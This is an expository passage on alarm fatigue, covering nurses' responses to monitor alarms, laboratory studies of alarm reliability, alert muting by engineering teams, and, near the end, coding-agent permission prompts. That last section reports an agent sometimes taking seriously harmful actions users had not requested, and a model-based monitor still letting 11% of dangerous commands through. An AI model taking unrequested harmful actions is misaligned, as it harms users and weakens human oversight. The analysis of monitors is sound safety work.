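| **Ward, 80 or more** | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min | 15.6 min (11.0–20.1) |

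A regression estimated how much longer nurses take to respond as the number of earlier alarms rises. Between the groups with the fewest and the most earlier alarms, the modeled response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. Both increases were statistically significant, but the differences between the middle and highest groups were not.

The observed times on the ward are harder to interpret. After 80 or more needless alarms, nurses answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest needless alarms. But they took 57.6 minutes to answer three-quarters, compared with 17.8 minutes in that group. They may have gone promptly to some alarms and left others. A few long absences could also produce this pattern, because several of the 58 alarms may have sounded during a single absence.

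Bonafide and colleagues called the work exploratory. Their sample was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill the patient, and a nurse who is occupied with another child will respond late however many alarms she has heard before. Slow responses might even cause high alarm counts, since a loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until somebody reattaches it. The count also left out alarms from the nurse's other patients.

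Filming took place only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said they responded faster because of them. This probably shortened the measured delays, but it does not explain why the delays grew with the number of alarms. Bonafide and colleagues also cite a study by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues of adults recovering from orthopedic surgery, in which nurses responded more slowly to the quarter of patients with the most alarms. This makes it less likely that the pattern Bonafide and colleagues found was due to chance, but the Voepel-Lewis study did not isolate the effect of nonactionable alarms.

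### A larger study that adjusted for other causes

The Philadelphia group then ran a larger study to separate these influences, filming 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours between July 2014 and November 2015. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) describes the methods and calls the earlier project a pilot. This time the researchers filmed on a single medical unit, so that they could compare the same nurses under different conditions, and they did some of the filming at night. They now also counted it as a response if any member of the clinical staff looked at the central monitoring station.

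Bonafide and colleagues published a study of nurses' response times to alarms in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of the study's 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Several factors affected response time, but the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not.

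| Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Alarm for another condition: 10.4 min |
| Nurse with one patient: 3.5 min | Nurse with more than two patients: 10.6 min |
| Nurse with under a year's experience: 4.4 min | Nurse with a year or more: 8.8 min |
| Patient on the complex care service: 5.3 min | Other patients: 11.1 min |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention: 5.5 min | Earlier alarms had not: 10.7 min |
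| No family in the room: 6.3 min | Family in the room: 11.7 min |

Nurses with a single patient responded three times as fast as those with more than two. The pilot could not rule out workload, among other explanations, and workload may account for part of the association it found. Bonafide and colleagues had also suspected in 2015 that nurses would respond faster to a patient who had already needed rescuing. The second study supports this, since nurses took about half as long to respond when a patient's earlier alarms had required intervention.

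The second study weakens the case that recent alarms slow nurses down, but it doesn't settle the matter. It did not include intensive care, where the median response time in the pilot had risen most clearly, from 1.6 to 16 minutes. And because more than 99% of alarms on the medical unit needed no action, even a nurse who had just had two quiet hours had long experience of needless alarms. If that experience had slowed nurses' responses over years, a count of recent alarms would not show it.

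Experienced nurses' slower responses may reflect a habit learned from alarms that needed no action. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) and Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* both reported that nurses with "chronic alarm fatigue" respond more slowly. The closest factors the study measured were years of experience and time into the shift. CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary from the hospital that ran the study, reports that responses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift. But ordinary tiredness could explain that, and experienced nurses may be better at recognizing which alarms can wait.

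Even within that unit, the average delay across all patients may be shorter than the study found. The researchers needed written consent from a parent at the bedside, so the study left out children without visitors, and nurses responded more slowly when family was present.

### Why nurses decide not to go

The 2017 results suggest that nurses estimate how likely an alarm is to matter from what they know about the patient and the type of alarm. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) examined this more directly by having an observer follow nine nurses through 19 two-hour sessions and ask them to think aloud as they dealt with alarms.

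The observers recorded 207 responses. In 45 cases, nurses noticed the alarm from outside the patient's room, and in 30 of them (67%) they chose not to go in. The 67% covers only those 45 cases, although Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) gives it as the share of all monitor alarms without a response. The nurses usually had a clinical reason for staying out. The alarm had been brief, they had just assessed the child, or a parent or colleague was in the room and would call if something was wrong. Only 14 of the 207 responses (7%) involved a clinical intervention, such as adjusting the child's oxygen.

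Another reason Healio lists for not assessing a patient is that the patient had already had many false alarms. This is what one would expect from a desensitized nurse, but it is also sound reasoning about base rates. If a child's last 50 alarms came from a loose sensor, the next one probably will too.

These explanations cover only the alarms the nurses noticed. In the 17 sessions with complete data, the monitors recorded 483 alarms and the observers recorded 175 responses, or 36%. Nobody knows why the rest had no visible response. Some nurses said they could not hear one patient's alarm from another patient's room. Thinking aloud may also make decisions seem more deliberate than they usually are. No patient moved to intensive care during the sessions, so they did not test the nurses' judgment during a serious deterioration.

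Nurses in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit made similar distinctions. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, photographed the rooms of ten infants every five seconds for nearly 2,400 hours. The infants' devices raised 5,967 critical alarms, the most urgent category, and each also went to the nurses' handheld devices. A nurse arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms that began when no nurse was in the room.

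Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds of a response were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. Nurses also responded more often to longer alarms. Differences between the infants explained 30% of the variation in responses. Nurses responded less often to infants with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms seldom required action, and more often to those with an infection or bleeding in the brain.

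In a survey of 56 nurses on the same unit, most considered critical alarms relevant, but only 23% said they went to the room immediately. They first looked at the handheld device and often checked the infant's traces on another screen. Many alarms ended during these checks, since the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds and the typical slow-heartbeat alarm lasted 6. A camera pointed at the door would record no response, even if the nurse had checked the traces and correctly concluded that the infant had recovered. But Joshi and colleagues judged an alarm relevant if a nurse came, so we cannot tell from their data how often a nurse was wrong to stay away.

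Some studies treat any failure to investigate as a mistake. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classified 61% of intensive care nurses' responses as ineffective before the nurses received the manual, including alarms they ignored, answered late, or silenced without investigating the cause. A nurse who silenced an alarm because she knew her patient had just rolled over would fall into the same category as one who no longer paid attention.

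A busy nurse has little choice but to be selective about which alarms she answers. The 2017 study recorded about 21 alarms an hour per child, so a nurse with three patients would face about 64 an hour, or more than one a minute. With one actionable alarm in every 235, answering them all would mean 234 needless visits for each useful one and leave no time for other care.

### Telling desensitization from triage

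A nurse may respond late to an alarm because she has become desensitized, so that repeated alarms are less likely to prompt her to act. She may also be triaging, which means she notices the alarm but decides that something else should come first. Both fit Ruskin and Bliss's definition of alarm fatigue if excessive alarms are the cause. A desensitized nurse would also become slower to respond to serious alarms, whereas a nurse who was good at triage would still answer them quickly, however many needless alarms she had heard.

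The 2017 study supports the view that nurses triage alarms. CHOP Research Institute reports that nurses reached the actionable alarms in under a minute on average and concludes that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. Their quick responses to lethal rhythms also support this view.

But the definition of an actionable alarm may exaggerate the result. An alarm could count as actionable because it led to treatment, and a nurse who arrives quickly is more likely to find a problem that still needs treating. Ten minutes later, the child may have recovered. The reviewers reduced this bias by also counting alarms that had warranted treatment but resolved before anyone came, though they had to judge this from video and monitor data.

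There were also at most 50 of these alarms, probably too few to compare responses after quiet and noisy periods. Collecting 500 at the same rate would take about 5,500 hours of video. Joshi and colleagues cite a cost of more than $300 for each hour recorded and analyzed, so the total would exceed $1.6 million. Actionable alarms would accumulate faster in intensive care, where about one clinical alarm in eight was actionable in the pilot.

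In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from emergency departments at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one, so they were setting priorities. Confirmation times rose only slightly with the number of alarms, by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour for high-severity alarms and for about every 5 for low-severity alarms. However, confirming an alarm does not prove that anyone examined the patient.

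A more decisive study would randomly assign some beds to settings that produce fewer needless alarms, while keeping the nurses' workload the same. Independent reviewers who did not know how quickly anyone had responded would identify the serious alarms. If nurses reached those faster at the quieter beds, that would suggest desensitization. Equal speed at both would mean that needless alarms were delaying only the responses that could wait. The researchers would also have to ask nurses about alarms they had not answered, to learn whether they had decided those alarms could wait or had not noticed them.

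Responses at one New York hospital became slower as alarms fell, according to The Hospitalist's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times*. The physician who presented the results thought that nurses might need years to relearn that alarms deserve a response. Reducing a hospital's alarms may therefore not be enough to show how needless alarms affect nurses' responses. Laboratory experiments can control both the alarms and the workload, though with less at stake.

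Even a skilled nurse who judges alarms by a patient's history of false ones will be right most of the time but will tend to respond late to the first real one. Parents in the room can also falsely reassure her if they don't recognize what is happening. The effect on the patient is much the same whether the nurse misjudged the alarm or never noticed it.

### Evidence of harm to patients

Official investigations have linked alarm fatigue to individual deaths. Apart from the Joint Commission's cases, the best-known finding is from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the US public health insurance programs, and concerns a hospital patient whose death drew wide press attention in 2010. Drew and colleagues recount that several alarms for a low heart rate preceded the patient's cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The agency called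 this "indicative of alarm fatigue which contributed to the patient's death".

The evidence that fatigue was the reason is indirect. Staff who did not remember the alarms may have stopped noticing them, or they may have been out of earshot.

Individual cases also cannot show how often needless alarms lead to harm. Bonafide and colleagues noted a lack of earlier evidence linking nonactionable alarms to patient harm, and their pilot measured response times, not medical outcomes. Harm is hard to study because serious events are rare compared with alarms. In the San Francisco units, 17 of the 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month, or about one patient for every 22,000 audible alarms. Only some arrests follow an alarm that staff missed, so researchers would need data from many hospitals to find out whether patients fare worse where needless alarms are more common.

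## How people adjust to an unreliable alarm

In laboratory experiments, researchers decide what share of the alarms are true and randomly assign people to each share. They plant the faults themselves, so nobody has to judge afterwards which alarms were true. But the participants are mostly students, who usually risk no more than a smaller bonus.

*Cry Wolf* (1984) describes an early series of such experiments, in which the psychologist Breznitz studied people under threat of an electric shock. In one version, a sequence of warnings preceded the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz looked for effects of false alarms on fear and on protective behavior separately, since a person may stop feeling afraid and still take the precaution. Later experiments mostly left out the threat and measured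 how often and how quickly people responded to alarms.

### Answering as often as the alarm is true

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a task that demanded mental effort and quick movements, and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, which means they answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. The other 10% or so answered either every alarm or none. Bliss (1993) reports in his dissertation on this work, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on response rates.

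Probability matching produces more wrong decisions than an all-or-none rule. If 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Outside alarm research, Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes the same habit. People tend to spread their choices over several options even when this reduces their total reward.

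Average response rates can also falsely suggest matching. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments in which 256 students played the operator of a chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers of the finished product and flagged those it classified as defective. The students could send a container back for rework or let it pass, while also doing arithmetic to order supplies.

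The alarm had 80% recall and a 40% false-positive rate in every condition. Manzey and colleagues varied only the share of defective containers, from about 5% to about 82%, which raised the alarm's precision from 10% to 90%. Each student worked at one level of precision. Students practiced on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of the alarm's actual hits and errors.

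In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, those whose alarms were 10% true answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were 70% or 90% true answered nearly all. This resembles matching at the low end, but few individuals behaved like the average. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, three answered nearly all, and the other 16 answered some. Those 16 usually answered more than exact matching would predict, for example 66% when half the alarms were true.

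A team that looks only at its overall response rate could make the same mistake. If engineers answer 50% of alerts, each of them may be answering about half, or half of them may be answering every alert while the rest have stopped answering. In the second case, whether a real fault gets attention depends on who is on duty.

### When ignoring an alarm is rational

Whether to answer an alarm depends on its precision *p*, the cost of answering *c*, and the loss *L* that answering prevents if the alarm is true. On average, answering saves *p* × *L* and costs *c*, so it is worthwhile when

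*p* > *c* / *L*

Suppose investigating one of the retailer's alerts takes half an hour of an engineer's time, worth $50, and a harmful release left running costs $1,000. Answering alerts is then worthwhile as long as precision is above 5%. At the 28% precision calculated earlier, each answer saves $230 on average after subtracting the cost of the engineer's time. But if the fault would cost only $100, the break-even precision is 50%. At 28%, each answer then loses $22 on average, and the engineer would do better to ignore every such alert.

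The formula assumes that an investigation always finds the fault in time to prevent the loss. If investigations succeed only half the time, the break-even precision doubles, to 10% in the first example. The formula must also count the other work a person gives up to answer the alarm, such as caring for other patients.

When alarms look alike, the best policy under the formula is to answer all of them or none. Answering some of them makes sense only if the person has some evidence about which alarms are more likely to be true, such as the patient's history or the type of request that failed.

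In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, a correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the break-even precision was 50%. The students who ignored nearly all alarms at 10% or 30% precision were therefore maximizing their points. They also had more time for the arithmetic, and students in the groups with lower precision completed more orders. Those who answered some of the alarms gave up points, perhaps because they were reluctant to do nothing while an alarm was on.

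The same behavior would be dangerous in a real plant, where a missed defect may do far more harm than a needless check. Manzey and colleagues suggest that where misses are very harmful and operators cannot check an alarm, employers should require a response to every alarm, as airlines usually do with collision-avoidance warnings in the cockpit. Where precision is above 50%, they suggest automating the response, because people would answer nearly every alarm anyway. The second suggestion fits their simulation, which penalized both kinds of error equally. An automatic rollback with 51% precision would reverse almost as many sound releases as harmful ones, so a team would first have to compare the harm of reversing a sound release with that of leaving a harmful one in place.

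People can also underuse a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants received an accurate aid's verdict and an estimate of how certain that verdict was. They still performed close to what the least efficient models of how a person might combine the aid's judgment with their own would predict. Pairs of people working together combined their judgments much more efficiently.

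### When people can check for themselves

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check a container before deciding. The student chose the container from a menu and waited two seconds for an image of its heat distribution. The image always gave the right answer. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on the orders.

This almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them, and no student ignored nearly all of them. Students made the correct decision on 98% of alarms at 10% precision but only 82% at 70% precision, because they more often trusted the more precise alarm without checking.

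Checking alarms left students less time to complete orders. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, they completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Eight seconds was long enough to complete most of another order, and each order earned 1.5 points. At 10% precision, checking an alarm rather than ignoring it gained four points on one alarm in ten, or 0.4 points on average. Checking those alarms therefore probably lost students more points than it gained, although it was clearly worthwhile at 50% precision.

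Students were also inconsistent about risk. At 90% precision, many accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container without checking it. At 10% precision, they would not accept a 10% chance of letting a bad one through, although both errors carried the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues think that the chemical plant story may have made a miss seem worse, or that people mind an error less when it comes from following an alarm. A miss often is worse outside the laboratory, so the students may have followed a habit that is sensible there but was not rewarded in the experiment.

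The third experiment, with 60 students, added a second reading to each check, which lengthened it to about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less often, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The fourth, also with 60 students, kept the eight-second check and added another task, opening and closing valves in the right order. The added task reduced checking more than the extra six seconds had, and the cry-wolf effect returned at the lowest precision, where 10% of alarms were true. Students in that group ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

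Air traffic controllers can check an alert for themselves because their radar screen shows the aircraft. A conflict alert makes the labels of two aircraft flash when they are due to come too close within two or three minutes (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012, *Separation Management*). In a 2009 field study, Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for a cry-wolf effect among American controllers, using recorded flight tracks from around 500 of these alerts. Nearly half of the alerts were false. Control centers with more false alerts also had more alerts without a response, but the study found no sign that controllers there ignored true alerts or took longer to respond. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert began.

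This is strong evidence that a high share of false alarms does not always make people miss real ones. The controllers were working with real aircraft, and many already knew about the conflict, so the alert served as a backup to their own attention. But the researchers could not assign false alerts at random, and the control centers may have differed in other ways. Also, about half of the alerts were true, while only 13% of clinical alarms in the Philadelphia intensive care unit needed action. The study therefore doesn't show what controllers would do if nine alerts in ten were false.

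### Trusting the silence

An alarm system also conveys information when it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to do what an alarm calls for when it sounds, from reliance, the tendency to take no action while it is silent. An engineer who investigates every alert has high compliance, and one who opens the dashboard only when an alert fires has high reliance.

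In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. A smoke detector that often goes off when someone makes toast but has never missed a fire can still be trusted when it is silent. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley that was published as an article in 2007, tested whether people behave this way.

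Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no aid, and the other three had alarms with different error patterns. The researchers told students with an imperfect alarm which kind of error to expect. The table gives each alarm's record over 80 trials and the average time students took to report a fault after a true alarm.

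| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed faults | Correct silences | Time to report a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | – | – | – | 0.91 s |
| **Perfect** | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.41 s |
| **Prone to false alarms** | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 1.69 s |
| **Prone to misses** | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance: when the alarm that tended to miss faults sounded, students responded as quickly as those with a perfect alarm. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms responded at less than a quarter of that speed, probably because they were checking the gauge first. They were also worse at telling faults from safe readings than students with no alarm.

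False alarms also reduced reliance. The alarm that produced them never missed a fault, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while it was silent. Yet during silent periods they tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may reduce trust in the whole system because they are more noticeable than misses, or that people may look ahead to be ready to judge the next alarm. The frequent sounds may also have been distracting. With only about eight students in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

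Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms made people distrust silence. In their first experiment, all the students in the three groups where silence was most trustworthy relied on it, although the alarm's precision in those groups ranged from 10% to 50%. However, the researchers had not designed the experiments to test this effect, and precision and the trustworthiness of silence changed together. The effect therefore remains uncertain, and it may depend on how irritating the alarms are.

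The effect of precision on compliance is better established. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from 22 studies in which people worked with an imperfect alarm while doing another task. For every 10-point rise in precision, the share of alarms people acted on without checking rose by about 7 points. When silence became more trustworthy by the same amount, the share of silences they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points. People also checked less often as the system improved, but only three articles supplied data on checking alarms and only two on checking silences.

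### The 70% figure

A well-known estimate, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, is that an automated aid stops being useful when its reliability falls below about 70%. According to Rein and colleagues, the review used 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people's performance with and without an imperfect aid. Each comparison received a positive score if the aid significantly helped and a negative score if it significantly hurt. A line fitted through the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

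Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect rather than its statistical significance. They rejected several of the original studies, mostly for lacking a proper comparison without the aid, and added newer ones. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed zero at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and without them there would be no crossing point. One was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, whose imperfect alarms were both 60% reliable, and the other came from the same research group and used a similar task.

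The figure is also easy to misapply, because "reliability" here means the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, including those in which it correctly gives no alert. The retailer's alert, with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, is 95% reliable by this definition, although 72% of its alerts are false. When 2% of releases are harmful, an alert that never fired would be 98% reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was well above 65% when they counted correct non-alerts generously, but below 65% when they excluded them.

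They also looked for a similar cutoff for precision and found no reliable relationship between precision and the benefit of the aid. This is consistent with the evidence that precision affects compliance, because a person may answer an imprecise alarm less often and still perform better with it than without it, especially if the alternative is watching a gauge continuously. A team therefore cannot use 70%, or any other figure from these reviews, as a minimum precision for its alerts.

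### From the laboratory to agent monitoring

None of these participants supervised an AI agent. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants judged about six containers a minute, knew the alarm's error rates, and could check it against perfect data. An engineer on call may judge a handful of alerts a day without knowing how often the alerts are correct. Reading an agent's record takes far longer than looking at a heat image, and replaying a failed conversation may not reproduce the fault.

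The finding most likely to apply to engineers is that people comply with an alarm less as its precision falls, since this appears in many experiments with different alarms and tasks. It also follows from the cost calculation, so it could happen even when engineers are careful and rested. The cry-wolf effect plausibly returns under a heavier workload for the same reason, but the direct evidence comes from one experiment with 12 people at each level of precision.

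The benefit of letting people check depends much more on the task. Lengthening a check from eight seconds to 14 had little effect, but that result can't be extended to checks that take half an hour. An alert that opens directly on the failed refund call is closer to the students' heat image than one that reports only a rise in the error rate. Controllers were also already watching the aircraft when the alert began. Few agent teams have this advantage, and an engineer who has not looked at the agent all day must start without any context.

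Reliance may be a bigger problem with agents than it was in most of these experiments. If 5% of conversations are faulty, about 98% of those left unflagged by the Gemini judge described earlier are sound. When silence was that reliable, the students in the second experiment hardly ever checked it, and they were right not to spend time on it. But the judge would still miss 45% of the faulty conversations. Engineers who behaved like the students would rarely see those conversations, so they would have little reason to start checking.

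## How software and agent teams come to mute alerts

The students in those experiments could ignore an alarm but could not change it. Engineers usually control their own alerts, so they can also mute one by switching it off, lowering its weight or sending it where nobody reads it. An engineer who ignores an alert tonight may still answer it tomorrow, but muting it also hides it from her colleagues on later shifts.

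### From a noisy alert to a silent one

Suppose the retailer's monitoring system pages the engineer on duty when more than 2% of refund calls time out within ten minutes. The payment provider backs up its database at about 2 a.m. every night, and for a while 4% of calls time out. The agent retries them and the customers get their money, but the page still wakes the engineer, who reads the logs and finds nothing to fix.

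After two weeks she stops reading the logs. She acknowledges each page on her phone so that it doesn't escalate to a colleague, then goes back to sleep. The team's records now show a response within a minute, faster than when she investigated. A quick acknowledgement does not prove that anyone looked, as with the alarm confirmations in the Swedish emergency departments.

The team then raises the threshold to 5%, and the nightly pages stop. A few months later the backups have grown, time-outs reach 6%, and the pages return. The team redirects the alert to a chat channel that receives several hundred automatic messages a day. In the spring, someone cleaning up the monitoring system sees that nobody has acted on the alert for months and disables it. In the summer, a new version of the agent starts sending refund requests in a form that one bank can't process. About 8% of refund calls time out,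 and the retries fail too. The original alert would have paged the team within ten minutes, but now the retailer learns about the fault from its customers.

Each step looked sensible when the team took it. Under the calculation described earlier, a page that never requires action is not worth answering. But that calculation depends on the alert's precision, which the team could no longer estimate once it stopped investigating. If a real fault had begun at 2 a.m. in the third week, the engineer would have acknowledged the page without investigating, and the records would have shown another page that needed no action. Raising the threshold also stopped alerts about faults affecting 2% to 5% of calls at any hour, even though the backups caused trouble only at night.

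A team can come to mute alerts faster in an alert storm, when one fault sets off dozens of alerts at once. The quickest response is to acknowledge them all together, including any unrelated alert that arrives in the same few minutes.

Cases of ignored alerts tend to become public only after serious harm. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected malware that was stealing customers' credit card data and sent alerts to the company's security team. According to an opinion column in SC Media, the team overlooked the alerts because it had been dealing with so many false positives. But the team may instead have been short-staffed, or have read the alerts and misjudged them.

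### What engineers and analysts report

In a February 2026 survey, 44% of organizations reported an outage in the past year "directly linked to suppressed or ignored alerts". The figure comes from a press release by NeuBird AI, which sells software for handling alerts, titled *New Study Finds Alert Fatigue Has Become a Production Reliability Risk* (2026). The release names no outside sponsor or polling firm, and it also announces $19.3 million in new funding and a new product.

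The 1,039 respondents worked at organizations with at least 100 employees. Only 40% were practitioners, such as software engineers and system administrators. Another 40% led IT or engineering teams, and 20% were top executives, who may not know which alerts their staff dismiss. Among executives, 74% said their organization actively used AI to manage incidents, compared with 39% of practitioners. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), an interview study, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues found that managers and analysts in security operations centers also disagree about what is going wrong there.

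The 44% is the share of organizations that had at least one outage caused by an ignored alert in a year, not the share of incidents caused by ignored alerts. A company that handles ten incidents a month has a 44% chance of at least one such incident over a year even if ignored alerts cause only about 0.5% of its incidents. On a page promoting its product, NeuBird AI instead describes the 44% as teams that had an "incident" tied to an ignored alert, and many incidents are less serious than an outage.

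The survey's other answers are consistent with this path to muting. Among on-call teams, 77% received at least ten alerts a day, and 57% said that fewer than 30% of their alerts were actionable. Among engineers, 83% ignored or dismissed alerts "at least occasionally", which could mean once a month or every night. But 78% of organizations had at least one incident in which no alert fired. Some of those teams may have muted the relevant alert, while others never had one. A team that deletes alerts in response to the 44% figure could therefore have more incidents in which no alert fires.

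Grafana Labs (2026), which also sells monitoring software, found that 30% of respondents to its survey named alert fatigue as an obstacle to faster incident response, nearly double the share for any other answer. These opinions show that engineers consider alert fatigue a serious problem, but they don't measure how much it slows people's responses. The Philadelphia researchers needed cameras to measure that.

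Academic researchers have paid more attention to security analysts. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked analysts about the quality of their alarms. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate. Analysts complained of many false positives but attributed most to legitimate activity that had correctly triggered a rule. For example, copying a large database for a planned move may look just like theft. These are true alarms that need no action, like most of the needless ones in the Philadelphia intensive care unit.

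The distinction helps reconcile figures that seem to conflict. SC Media's column cites a survey in which 43% of security teams said that more than 40% of their cloud security alerts were false positives, so the other 57% believed that most of their alerts were true. In NeuBird AI's survey, 57% of teams said that fewer than 30% of alerts needed action. The surveys covered different people, but both results could hold in a single company because a true alert may not need action.

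Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) studied 12 staff members at one security operations center as they judged real alarms, and found that 83% of their decisions were correct. So people who work with noisy alarms every day can still judge them fairly well when they examine them, though these 12 may have been more careful than usual because they were taking part in a study. Like the "reliability" figures described earlier, the 83% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the alarms needed action.

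### Permission prompts as alarms

Much larger counts exist for coding agents, which often ask permission before they act. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users for permission before it changed files or ran most commands, until Anthropic began changing that default in August 2026. Each request works like an alarm because it interrupts the user to report a possible danger that usually isn't there. Unlike a page sent to an engineer, a permission prompt stops the agent until somebody answers, so a tired user has an incentive to approve it unread rather than ignore it.

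Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves that users are inattentive, since a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were acceptable. When Claude presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them probably just want a different design, but they must have read the plan to know that.

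Anthropic also measured attention directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it would record. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

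Alarm fatigue would produce that decline, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work. Others may not have cared because they had nothing to lose if the agent damaged a project that wasn't theirs, so developers working on their own machines may well do better. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by approving faster and reading less.

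Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model checks each action in place of the user.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it allowed, so having them review its decisions would have added very little. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

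Anthropic's data from real work suggest the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less certain because a model graded the harm and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or their caution.

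Many users have muted the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because such a program can run shell commands itself. The share of users with these rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely.

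These figures come from users' settings and sessions, so they measure muting more directly than any survey, but they do not record users' reasons. A user may turn off prompts because she has stopped reading them, wants to leave the agent working over lunch, or runs it on a spare machine where it can do little damage.

Sandboxes can also reduce prompts by limiting the files and network connections an agent can reach and letting it work freely within those limits. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use, which would reduce 50 prompts to eight. If all the prompts that disappeared were harmless, the share worth refusing would be about six times as high. The 84% figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

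### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic has written that users pay less attention to each approval as they see more of them. An Anthropic study from February 2026, as reported by The Decoder, found that experienced Claude Code users skip manual approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%.

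Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The air traffic controllers did something similar when they watched the aircraft themselves and treated the alert as a backup.

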